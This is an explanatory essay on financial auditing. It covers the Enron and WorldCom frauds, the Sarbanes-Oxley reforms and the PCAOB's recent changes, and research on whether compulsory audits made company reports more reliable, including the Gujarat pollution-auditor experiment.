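Enron was a Houston energy company that had moved into trading and into investments in young technology businesses. It kept some of its debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that were supposed to be independent. Accounting rules then let Enron leave out such a partnership if outside investors had put up at least 3% of the partnership's capital and that money was at risk.

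In 1997 Enron used a partnership called Chewco to buy out an outside investor's half of a joint venture for $383 million. Most of the money was borrowed, and Enron guaranteed much of the borrowing. The outsiders needed to have at least

0.03 × 383 = 11.5 million dollars

at risk. They appeared to have just about that much, but $6.6 million of it sat in reserve accounts that protected the bank behind the investment. Only about $4.9 million, or 1.3%, was really at risk. The venture and its debts should therefore have been in Enron's accounts from the start. Correcting this removed about $400 million of the profit that Enron had reported from 1997 to 2000.

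Andersen said that Enron had concealed the reserve agreement. In November 2001, Andersen notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts, as section 10A required, but Enron went bankrupt a month later.

Andersen cannot claim that Enron hid the Raptors, four entities that Enron set up in 2000 to protect itself against falls in the value of its investments. The entities were tied to a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, and their main asset was Enron's stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself with its own shares. Suppose that Enron owns a technology investment worth $100 million, and a Raptor that holds $100 million of Enron shares promises to cover any loss. If the investment falls to $40 million, the Raptor owes Enron $60 million, which it can pay only if its shares are still worth at least that much. If the shares have also lost half their value,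 the Raptor has $50 million and is $10 million short.

Both the investments and the shares did fall. An inquiry by Enron's board later found that the Raptors had let Enron overstate its pre-tax earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Enron had also given the Raptors shares in return for IOUs and counted about $1 billion of the IOUs as an increase in shareholders' equity, although it had not yet been paid. Andersen missed or accepted this basic error until the autumn of 2001.

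Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advising on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, so it was auditing transactions it had helped to design. Carl Bass, a member of the firm's technical standards group, objected to some of the accounting. The Houston partners overrode him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained. That February, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but decided to stay, and one noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year.

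Enron does not fit easily with DeAngelo's theory that a large audit firm has too much to lose to shield one client. Enron accounted for well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had a strong incentive to protect its reputation by being strict. That incentive was much weaker for the partners in Houston, who depended heavily on Enron and could overrule the specialists.

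In October 2001 Andersen's staff began shredding Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm.

### WorldCom's line costs

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. The company carried long-distance calls and internet traffic, and paid other telephone companies to use their lines. These "line costs" were its largest expense. From early 2001, its finance department moved some of these costs from expenses to assets, as though WorldCom had bought equipment.

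If a company pays $1 billion to use phone lines and records it as an expense, its profit falls by $1 billion that year. If it records the same payment as a purchase of equipment that will last 20 years, its profit falls by only $50 million that year. WorldCom recorded about $3.8 billion of expenses this way over five quarters, which turned its losses into reported profits. In 1999 and 2000 it had also reduced its reported costs by drawing on money set aside for future bills. The total misstatement eventually came to about $11 billion.

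The entries were few, enormous and often in round numbers, with no documents to support them. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, traced them in the spring of 2002. Andersen, which rated WorldCom as a client of the highest risk, could have traced them too. But WorldCom refused it access to the computerized ledger where the entries appeared, and Andersen did not insist or tell the audit committee.

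Andersen relied instead on comparing each figure with the previous period's and asking about large changes. This test missed the fraud because the finance department was making false entries to keep line costs steady as a share of revenue. The telecommunications market was collapsing at the time, so the lack of change should have made Andersen suspicious.

WorldCom announced the $3.8 billion error on June 25, 2002. Accountants had opposed a reform bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland, but three weeks after WorldCom's announcement the Senate passed a version of it 97 to 0. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

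### Inspection by a body the profession does not run

The Act ended self-regulation for auditors of public companies. They must register with the PCAOB, follow its auditing standards and open their files to its inspectors. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. It can fine auditors, suspend them or cancel a firm's registration.

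PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, so a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The firm can contest the draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

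Congress also tried to keep the profession from gaining control of the new body. The Public Oversight Board's last chairman had testified that public members would find it hard to dominate a board that included practicing auditors, even if the auditors were a minority. The PCAOB therefore has five full-time members appointed by the SEC, exactly two of whom must be or have been CPAs. Compulsory fees on public companies, later extended to brokers and dealers, provide most of its funding.

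After Enron, it looked risky for accounting standard-setters to rely on voluntary donations. According to a speech published by the PCAOB, an international accounting standards body had asked Enron for $500,000. The Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit wrote in an email that the company's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring "any formal or informal access to this process".

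### The auditor's ties and the company's controls

Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, computer system design, valuations and internal auditing. They can still prepare tax returns if the company's audit committee approves. The ban would have cost Andersen part of the $27 million it earned from Enron for other services, but the $25 million audit fee would still have been a strong reason to keep the client happy.

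The partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave that audit after five years. Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms as well, but ordered a study instead. A new partner from the same firm looks at the accounts afresh, but inherits the previous partner's decisions and is reluctant to lose the firm a client. Another provision bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began.

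The audit committees of listed companies now hire, pay and oversee the auditor, much as the SEC had recommended after McKesson & Robbins. All committee members must be independent directors. An auditor who was refused access, as WorldCom's was, would now have to report the refusal to directors who do not work for management. But Enron already had an audit committee of well-qualified outsiders, and they approved of Fastow's arrangements, so the committee's legal power helps only if its members ask hard questions.

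Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood, much as Colonel Carter had thought proper in 1933. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if he does so willfully. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, was acquitted in 2005 after arguing that subordinates had deceived him.

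Section 404 turned the SEC's abandoned 1979 proposal into law. Part (a) requires a company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year, and part (b) requires the auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

In the example of the company with $40 million in cash, an ordinary audit could establish that the money was in the bank on December 31. Suppose one employee can both send payments and reconcile the bank statements. The balance may be correct, but the company has no reliable way of noticing if he starts stealing in January. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would go undetected, the auditor must report a "material weakness" even if the accounts are correct. WorldCom's controls would presumably have failed this test, since a few people could move billions of dollars between accounts without documents.

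### Who no longer needs an opinion on controls

Section 404(b) was expensive from the start because the auditor has to test the company's internal controls. Small companies pay a larger share of their revenue for this than big ones do. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, and then Congress exempted them. In the table, "public float" means the market value of the shares held by outside investors.

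| Year | Change | Companies excused from the auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Mostly those with a public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | JOBS Act | Newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion (since raised for inflation), for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC rule | Also those with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million |
| 2026 | SEC proposal, not final in early November | Those with a public float below $2 billion, and all companies in their first five years of reporting |

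All these companies still need an ordinary audit, and their managers still have to assess the controls. The 2026 proposal would remove only the auditor's separate attestation (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*). A company would have to stay above the new threshold for two years in a row before the full requirements applied (Seyfarth, *Less Is More?*, 2026).

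The SEC's best argument is that the proposal would affect many companies but little of investors' money. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that about 81% of some 6,000 companies would be exempt, but that they account for only 6.5% of the total public float. These roughly 4,850 companies include some that are already exempt. The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public.

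Measuring the exemption by today's market value leaves out its effect on new companies. Even a very large newly listed company would need no auditor's opinion on its controls for five years, while the current rules would normally require one by its second annual report. Controls are often weakest in companies that have grown fast. The case for relief is much stronger for an established business with a float of $100 million.

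Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but urged the SEC not to adopt this version. He argues that Congress meant the relief for new companies to be temporary, while the SEC would make it the permanent norm for most companies. He also doubts that the SEC has the authority to do this. In 2010 Congress defined the exempt companies by referring to the SEC's filing categories, so the SEC can enlarge the exemption by redrawing a category. Georgiev thinks a change covering four companies in five may be too large to justify by that cross-reference.

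### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 Republicans in the House tried to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The House Financial Services Committee approved the plan on April 30 (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025), and on May 22 the House passed it 215 to 214 as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass a bill of that kind with a simple majority, but under its Byrd rule every provision must be about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian decided on June 19 that this provision was a change of policy rather than a budget measure, so it would need 60 votes. In *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* (2025), Flook judged that it almost certainly could not get them, and the provision was dropped.

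Supporters of the merger saw little reason to have two regulators when the SEC already appointed the PCAOB's members, approved its budget and could punish auditors itself. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, replied that its work could not simply be "cut and pasted" into the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*.

The strongest objection was that the merger would have ended the fees that pay for inspections (Ho, 2025, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*). Inspections would then have had to compete with everything else in the SEC's budget. A shortage of money had also helped to rule out federal auditors in 1933.

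### A smaller PCAOB with the same powers

The SEC changed the PCAOB a great deal without new legislation. In 2010 the Supreme Court had struck down the rule that let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, but left the rest of the PCAOB's structure in place. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, keeping only one member of the previous board. Logothetis had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after forty years there.

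The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, 9.4% below the previous year's. The budget cut the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" (SEC, 2026). In November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% less than in 2025.

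A cut of that size does not by itself cripple a regulator, and the PCAOB's legal powers and inspection timetable are unchanged. It has also proposed making permanent its temporary program for inspecting the auditors of brokers and dealers (PCAOB, *All Updates and News Releases*, 2026). But Cohn reported in August that it was closing its office for investors' concerns (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). In September it eased a standard on how firms control the quality of their own audits, which was due to take effect on December 15 after the SEC approved the changes.

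Logothetis wants inspectors to spend more of their time on those quality controls. He argued in June 2026, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, that inspectors can learn little about a whole firm from a handful of audits, especially as the PCAOB does not choose them by statistical sampling. The Andersen case supports his argument, since people in the firm knew the correct accounting treatment but its procedures did not make the Houston partners use it.

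Under Logothetis's plan, the public might learn less, because criticisms of quality controls can stay private while findings about individual audits go straight into the public report. Peer reviewers had also examined firms' systems, and had dismissed bad audits as isolated lapses. Logothetis says that inspectors will keep reviewing individual audits and that he does not intend to hide findings in less visible parts of the reports. The main test of his plan is whether inspectors continue to do as many detailed audit reviews.

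Some critics think inspections have already become too lenient. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, makes this case in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023 and 20% in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate for 2025 would have been 14% or 17%.

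Kramer puts the odds of the four firms' latest improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. That calculation assumes a random sample, but the PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so inspectors could have found fewer deficiencies by choosing easier audits. The firms may also have improved. Kramer suspects that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, partly because the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, but he admits this is speculation. Outsiders cannot check because the draft reports are confidential by law. The audit committees of the firms' clients can ask to see what changed between the draft and final reports, and Kramer urges them to ask.

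## Did compulsory audits make company reports more reliable?

Most companies on American stock exchanges already had an auditor when the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 led to compulsory annual audits, so the requirement changed less than people tend to think. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings reports after 1934, but the Act also brought new disclosures and a new regulator, and researchers have not isolated the effect of the audits. The evidence is better for inspecting auditors and for ending companies' power to choose and pay their own. The best experiment on who should pay auditors involved polluting factories in India.

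### How many companies already had an auditor

*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) provides the fullest count. It used software to search scanned annual reports from 1,528 American companies, up to 1940, for the wording of an auditor's statement. About 91% of the companies traded on a stock exchange. The rest traded "over the counter", through dealers, where the 1934 Act did not require audits.

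| Year | Companies in the sample | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 69 | 28% |
| 1910 | 109 | 42% |
| 1920 | 292 | 58% |
| 1929 | 753 | 69% |
| 1932 | 681 | 76% |
| 1933 | 780 | 80% |
| 1934 | 777 | 84% |
| 1940 | 1,034 | 89% |

The final version, *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2025), has the same main conclusion, that early regulation mostly codified what companies and accountants were already doing. It uses a slightly different sample of 1,517 companies, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *What the ESG field can learn from the evolution of public company*, a summary from a co-author's business school.

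Audits were more common on the New York Stock Exchange than in this wider sample. The economist George Benston found in 1969 that 82% of the exchange's companies had an auditor in 1926 and 94% in 1934, so Colonel Carter's figure of 85% in 1933 seems about right.

To estimate the law's effect, Bourveau and colleagues first compared the years before and after 1934. The audit rate was about 16 percentage points higher afterwards, but it had been climbing for decades. Allowing for a steady upward trend reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points. They then compared companies that the rule covered with companies that it did not. The audit rate among covered companies rose by 5.7 points more than among over-the-counter companies, and by 7.9 points more than among transport companies, many of which answered to the Interstate Commerce Commission instead. Neither difference was statistically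 significant. They conclude that the law raised the audit rate by at most 8 points.

Eight percentage points is the largest of the estimates, but the true effect could be larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 19. Only 20% of companies had no auditor in 1933, so a rise of 8 points would mean the law led two-fifths of them to hire one.

The steady trend may hide some of the law's effect too. About 9% of companies that had not been audited the year before obtained an audit in 1928, compared with 18% in 1932, 26% in 1933 and 27% in 1934. Some of these companies were probably responding to the crash or to the Stock Exchange's new listing policy. But Congress was debating compulsory audits in the spring of 1933, and companies that expected the rule had little reason to wait for it. An estimate that treats 1933 as a year without regulation counts their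 audits as voluntary.

The sample also leaves out companies that never published a report or whose reports no library kept. These were presumably small, so the finding that most companies already had auditors applies mainly to established, listed businesses. It is weak evidence about new companies selling shares for the first time.

### Why companies paid for audits voluntarily

*The Demand for External Auditing* (Chow, 1982) examined 1926 data on 444 companies, 379 of them on the New York Stock Exchange. Companies with more debt were more likely to have an auditor, as were those whose loan agreements contained more terms based on accounting figures. If a loan bars a company from paying dividends once its cash falls below $5 million, for example, the lender will want someone to check the cash. So although no law required these audits, lenders may have required some of them.

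Companies also seem to have chosen their auditors with some care. Bourveau and colleagues compared the auditor each company hired with the others it could have hired. Companies favored firms that had many clients and did not depend heavily on one of them, as DeAngelo's theory would predict if they wanted an auditor that investors would believe. They also preferred firms with a nearby office and experience in their industry. These preferences were, if anything, stronger before 1934 than after. One possible reason is that companies may have cared less about who signed the audit, and mostly about its price, once they were buying it to satisfy the SEC rather than to impress investors.

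Shares in the companies that had volunteered for audits were easier to trade. Before 1934, their prices did not change on 21% of days, compared with 42% for companies that waited until the law required an audit. The audit may have attracted traders, or companies with active shareholders may have been more inclined to buy audits. The companies in the sample that never had an audit were larger and more profitable, and nearly all of those with dividend records paid dividends, so they could presumably do without new investors.

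Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, tested whether good reporting protected shareholders in the crash of October 1929. They rated the reports that 540 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had published before the crash, and compared the ratings with the changes in share prices. Shares in companies with better reports fell substantially less. Leftwich (2004), in a published discussion of the article, found it "incontrovertible", though not very surprising, that managers' incentives explain some of the differences in reporting.

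The result for the crash is harder to interpret. Companies with detailed reports may have had steadier businesses or more cautious managers, so their shares might have held up anyway. An audit was also only one part of good reporting, so the result does not isolate the auditor's contribution. It is still some evidence that reports had value before the SEC existed.

### What happened to companies that had to comply

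If investors value audits, companies that were audited only because the law required it should have gained market value and liquidity, meaning that investors could trade their shares more easily. Bourveau and colleagues looked for these gains in data from 1927 to 1940, comparing these companies with those that already had auditors and those that never had one.

Shares in the companies forced to hire auditors became easier to trade after 1934, but their larger improvement relative to companies that already had auditors came largely from changes in which companies were in the sample. The share of days on which their prices did not change fell from 42% to 34%, compared with a fall from 21% to 19% at the already audited companies. When the researchers followed the same companies over time, the extra improvement was less than 2 percentage points, and they could not distinguish it from chance.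 Market value showed no significant change either.

Companies forced to have an audit did better than companies that never had one. The share of days on which nobody traded their stock fell by about 9 percentage points more. This difference is statistically significant, but the authors describe it as weak evidence. Their caution seems right, because the comparison group was small and consisted of unusually large, profitable companies.

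The data are too imprecise to firmly support the authors' inference that forcing audits on reluctant companies brought little benefit. In the main comparison, the margin of error for market value runs from a loss of about 28% to a gain of about 20%. The test could easily have missed a 10% rise in a company's value, which would be an excellent return on an audit.

A second weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that the method cannot detect a benefit the law brought equally to all listed companies. Suppose that a newly audited company's shares and an already audited company's shares both rise from $20 to $24. In each case, $3 comes from the general recovery and $1 comes from investors trusting every listed company more now that all of them need auditors. The law has added $1 to each share, but the comparison shows no effect because both shares rose by the same amount.

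To check for this, they compared all exchange-traded companies with over-the-counter companies. The share of days without trading fell by about 7 percentage points more on the exchanges, but the difference disappeared when they gave larger companies more weight. They add that an audit should help the company that obtains it more than anyone else, and that the law forced audits on only a small part of the market. Both arguments are reasonable for the audit requirement alone, but they are weaker for the two Acts as a whole, because the Acts also affected companies that already had auditors. After 1933, an investor who bought newly registered shares could sue a careless auditor even if the company had hired auditors before the law required it.

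The study also looked for signs that auditors were doing more work. Their statements grew about 50% longer after 1934, but auditors took about the same time or slightly longer to sign them, and the number of accountants per company did not clearly rise. The share of statements that mentioned accounting principles rose from 3% to 38%, while fewer vouched for the company's financial position. Over-the-counter companies' statements changed in much the same way, which suggests that the profession's new standard form caused the changes, not the SEC. These findings fit the history of McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors were still leaving out the most useful tests in 1937.

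### Did investors trust earnings more after 1934?

Market value and liquidity are only indirect measures of whether a company's accounts are right, and direct evidence from the period is poor. Benston searched the literature for cases of financial fraud and found no sign that it was more common before 1934 than after. The historian Joel Seligman criticized Benston's search method, and his own review found far more fraud before the Act. Both counted cases that had been exposed and written about. A new regulator brings more cases to light, so even a perfect count of exposed cases would not show how many companies had lied.

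In 1973 Benston compared companies that had published their sales figures before 1934 with companies that had not. The Act required more new disclosure from the second group, but he found no measurable difference in how the two groups' share prices behaved when the Act came in. He concluded that the new disclosures had no apparent value to investors.

His test covered long periods in which many other things moved share prices. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, used the same two groups but looked only at the three days around each earnings announcement, and took account of whether the news was good or bad. When a company reports earnings 10% above last year's, its share price should jump if investors believe the figure and learn something from it, but should hardly move if they think the company made it up.

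Share prices moved more for a given amount of news after the Act, and the increase was larger at companies that had withheld their sales than at those that had not. The two groups had responded alike before 1934, so an older difference between them is less likely to explain the result. The increase was also larger in industries and states where the SEC was more active. Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, Zhao, Li and Xu found that share prices became steadier after the Act, especially at companies that had disclosed little before it. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen found that when Congress extended the Act to many over-the-counter companies in 1964, those companies' shares outperformed a comparison group.

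Audits may have contributed to this, but the timing suggests they were not the whole explanation. Companies gradually began publishing their sales, while investors' response to earnings rose at once and stayed higher. Binz and Graham take this as a sign that enforcement and other parts of the Act mattered more than the sales figures. They cannot say whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

A stronger reaction also shows only that investors trusted the figures more. Investors can trust false figures, as McKesson's shareholders did until December 1938. Concluding that reports became more accurate requires assuming that investors were not fooled more often than before. That seems likely on average, but share prices cannot prove it.

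### The benefits and costs of the 2002 reforms

Researchers have found it easier to study the inspections that began after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the PCAOB did not start inspecting every auditor at once. They could compare companies whose auditors were subject to inspection with companies whose auditors were not yet. Once the inspections applied, investors responded more strongly to earnings news and traded more when companies filed their annual reports. All these companies already had compulsory audits, so the improvement came from inspecting the auditors.

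Some foreign governments, including China's, for years kept PCAOB inspectors out of firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors who could expect an inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and to report material weaknesses in its controls. In DeAngelo's terms, they were more likely to report what they found. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the two groups of auditors did not show this difference before inspections began.

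The focus of inspections also seems to matter. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audit firms whose inspection reports had criticized their work on clients' controls. These firms later issued more adverse opinions on controls, and did so for clients whose accounts were in fact wrong.

The auditor's opinion on internal controls, required by section 404(b), cost much more than Congress expected. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the $75 million of publicly held shares at which the section first applied. Complying nearly doubled the audit fee, adding about $700,000. Companies above the threshold reported more cautious earnings, but on balance their market value fell. These figures come from the first years, when auditors tested almost everything, and they cover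 both the managers' own assessment and the auditor's opinion. In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors focus on the riskiest controls. An SEC survey in 2009 found that the average cost of complying with the whole section had fallen from $2.9 million to $2.3 million a year.

Exempting small companies has had a cost too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But about 9% of these companies seemed to have undisclosed serious weaknesses in their internal controls. They lost an estimated $719 million in later earnings because they did not fix these weaknesses. Their share prices also took longer to fall, which left the shares overvalued by an estimated $935 million.

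Adding the two losses would overstate the total, because part of the fall in share prices reflects the lost earnings, and when a price stays too high for a while, the sellers gain what the buyers lose. The estimate also depends on a statistical model to guess which companies were hiding weaknesses. Even so, the lost earnings alone are almost twice the fees saved. That is a reason to be careful about the SEC's 2026 proposal to exempt much larger companies, although those companies may have better controls.

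The reforms also affected organizations that Congress had not meant to regulate. Auditors became busier and more expensive, according to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*. Private companies cut their use of accountant-checked reports by 12% when borrowing from banks, and increases in nonprofits' audit fees more than doubled. Studies of listed companies alone miss these effects.

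### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

None of this research tests the oldest objection to the system, which is that the company pays the auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used the fees that companies disclosed in 2001 to test whether auditors were more lenient with companies that also paid them for consulting. Among companies in financial trouble, those that paid their auditors more for other work were no less likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. That is somewhat reassuring about consulting, but every company in the study had hired its own auditor, so the comparison cannot show how auditors would behave if somebody else hired them.

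Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) arranged that in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year and report to the state regulator. As in American financial auditing, each factory chose and paid its auditor. A factory that broke the limits risked closure if caught, so it had good reason to prefer an auditor who would not catch it.

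The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They left 240 under the usual system, chosen at random, and changed four things for the other 233:

- The regulator's partners assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could no longer shop for one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories, without warning, to repeat the auditor's measurements.
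- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one in eight of the violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if they had invented numbers to help their clients.

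Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. These firms had been able to measure the pollution all along, so better auditors or equipment cannot explain the difference.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations overall, with the worst polluters accounting for most of the cut. Nobody had tightened the limits, so the factories apparently cleaned up because they could no longer count on a false report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

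### What the Gujarat trial means for financial audits

Many people had suspected that an auditor's honesty can depend on who hires and pays him, but the trial was the first randomized experiment to show it. It also shows how large the effect can be. The findings are harder to apply to company accounts.

A similar reform in the United States would almost certainly have a smaller effect, because American auditors already have more to lose than Gujarat's did. Investors can sue them, the SEC can ban them, and PCAOB inspectors read their files. Gujarat's auditors faced few penalties in practice, and an honest reputation didn't help them win clients because a factory could always find a cheaper and more obliging firm. They misreported seven in eight violations, which left a great deal of room for improvement. Still, Enron gives good reason to expect some effect in the United States.

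A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than an audit. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the reading with the auditor's, whereas even PCAOB inspectors do not audit the company again. The closest match in accounting is a figure like a bank balance, which a second auditor could confirm with the bank. But the worst disputes are often over judgements, such as whether Enron's partnerships were really independent, and two honest accountants may disagree about those.

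The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one achieved. Random assignment might have done little if the factories could still have bribed the new auditor and nobody had repeated his measurements. The repeat checks might have worked almost as well with auditors the factories chose. A regulator that copied only the central payment would be relying on something the trial did not test by itself.

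Random assignment would also have a drawback in accounting that it hardly had in Gujarat, because it would discard auditors' knowledge of particular industries. An auditor needs to understand loans to audit a bank, and mining to audit a mining company. The companies that Bourveau and colleagues studied favored auditors who knew their industry. A regulator could draw lots among qualified firms, but only four firms audit most of the largest American companies. Excluding the current auditor and any firm that sells the company consulting might leave only one or two.

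The repeat checks look like the easiest part to borrow. Each year the PCAOB could pick a few audits at random and pay another firm to reconfirm the cash and the customers' debts. That would catch only simple frauds, but McKesson's was one. It would also provide an unbiased estimate of how often audited figures are wrong, which inspections do not.

### Should annual audits be voluntary?

The law may be requiring the wrong thing if most companies would hire auditors anyway and the trouble comes from managers controlling them. In *Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2006), the law professor O'Connor proposed ending the SEC's requirement for annual audits under the 1934 Act. Companies would still need certified accounts to sell new securities under the 1933 Act. Shareholders would gain a legal right to order an audit that they alone controlled, and the company would have to reimburse them. O'Connor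 also wanted stronger and more uniform licensing of accountants.

O'Connor starts with the British law that Congress borrowed from. In Britain's annual audit, a person elected by the shareholders checked on the directors, whom the shareholders could then remove. A separate audit of the prospectus informed people thinking of buying shares. O'Connor thinks American law copied the audit requirement without the relationship between auditors and shareholders. American auditors ended up with a duty to an "investing public" that neither hires nor dismisses them. The board hires them and is also responsible for the accounts they check.

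He also argues that compulsion made audits less valuable. When audits were voluntary, a company that bought a good one stood out. Once every company had to have one, managers came to see it as a tax and looked for the lowest price. Some evidence for this comes from Britain, which stopped requiring audits for many more small private companies in 2004. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, found that companies that kept their auditors received better credit ratings afterwards, although their audits had not changed, and companies that dropped their auditors received worse ones. Credit agencies could now take into account whether a company chose to be audited, which they could not do when audits were compulsory.

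American audits before 1934 give less reason to expect that companies would keep up voluntary audits. From 1925 to 1933, between 2% and 5% of the audited companies that Bourveau and colleagues followed had no audit statement the next year. From 1935 the figure was 2% or less. Some of these cases may be software errors, and most companies kept their auditors. But a company is most tempted to drop its auditor in a year when it has something to hide. Investors might notice and sell, as Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts, but by then the existing shareholders would already have lost money.

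If audits are left to shareholders, small investors have little reason to campaign for one. Suppose an audit would prevent a fraud that costs the shareholders of a $1 billion company $20 million. An investor who owns 0.1% would save $20,000, which is not enough to pay for a campaign to persuade the others. A pension fund with 8% would save $1.6 million and might well act. O'Connor's plan to have the company reimburse the audit would not solve this problem, because the investor's main expense is organizing the vote. The plan would work best at companies with a few large, attentive shareholders, where managers already have the least freedom.

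Shareholders who plan to sell soon may not want the truth published, because they gain from an inflated price at the expense of whoever buys from them. Lenders could require an audit in their contracts, as they did in the 1920s, but a person buying a hundred shares on the exchange could not negotiate. The 1934 Act made annual accounts available to that buyer on the same terms as everyone else.

British experience suggests that a shareholder vote alone does not make auditors tougher. Shareholders of British public companies still appoint the auditor each year, usually by approving the board's choice. KPMG audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years, until Carillion collapsed in January 2018 with large debts and very little cash. Under O'Connor's version, shareholders would control the audit itself as well as approve the auditor. Congress could give them that power without making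 annual audits voluntary.

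## Which corporate disclosures are still not audited?

Auditors give an opinion on only part of what a public company must publish. They audit the annual financial statements and review the quarterly ones, which takes much less work. They give no opinion on management's account of the business, the company's list of risks or its reports of cyberattacks. Climate disclosure rules have been the main recent attempt to extend independent checks beyond the financial statements. The SEC's climate rule never took effect, and the European Union has scaled back its own. California collected its first emissions reports in November 2026 without requiring anyone to check them.

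### What an auditor does with each part of a filing

A listed American company files an annual report on Form 10-K, three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K when something important happens in between.

| Part of the filings | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Annual financial statements and notes | Audit them and publish an opinion |
| Internal controls over financial reporting | Audit them, unless the company is exempt |
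| Quarterly financial statements | Review them, usually without publishing a report |
| Management's discussion of the year's results | Read it for conflicts with the accounts |
| Risk factors in the annual report | Read them for conflicts with the accounts |
| Form 8-K on a cyberattack | Nothing |

In a quarterly review, the auditor mainly compares the figures with those of earlier periods and questions managers. Andersen relied on much the same methods at WorldCom and missed the fraud.

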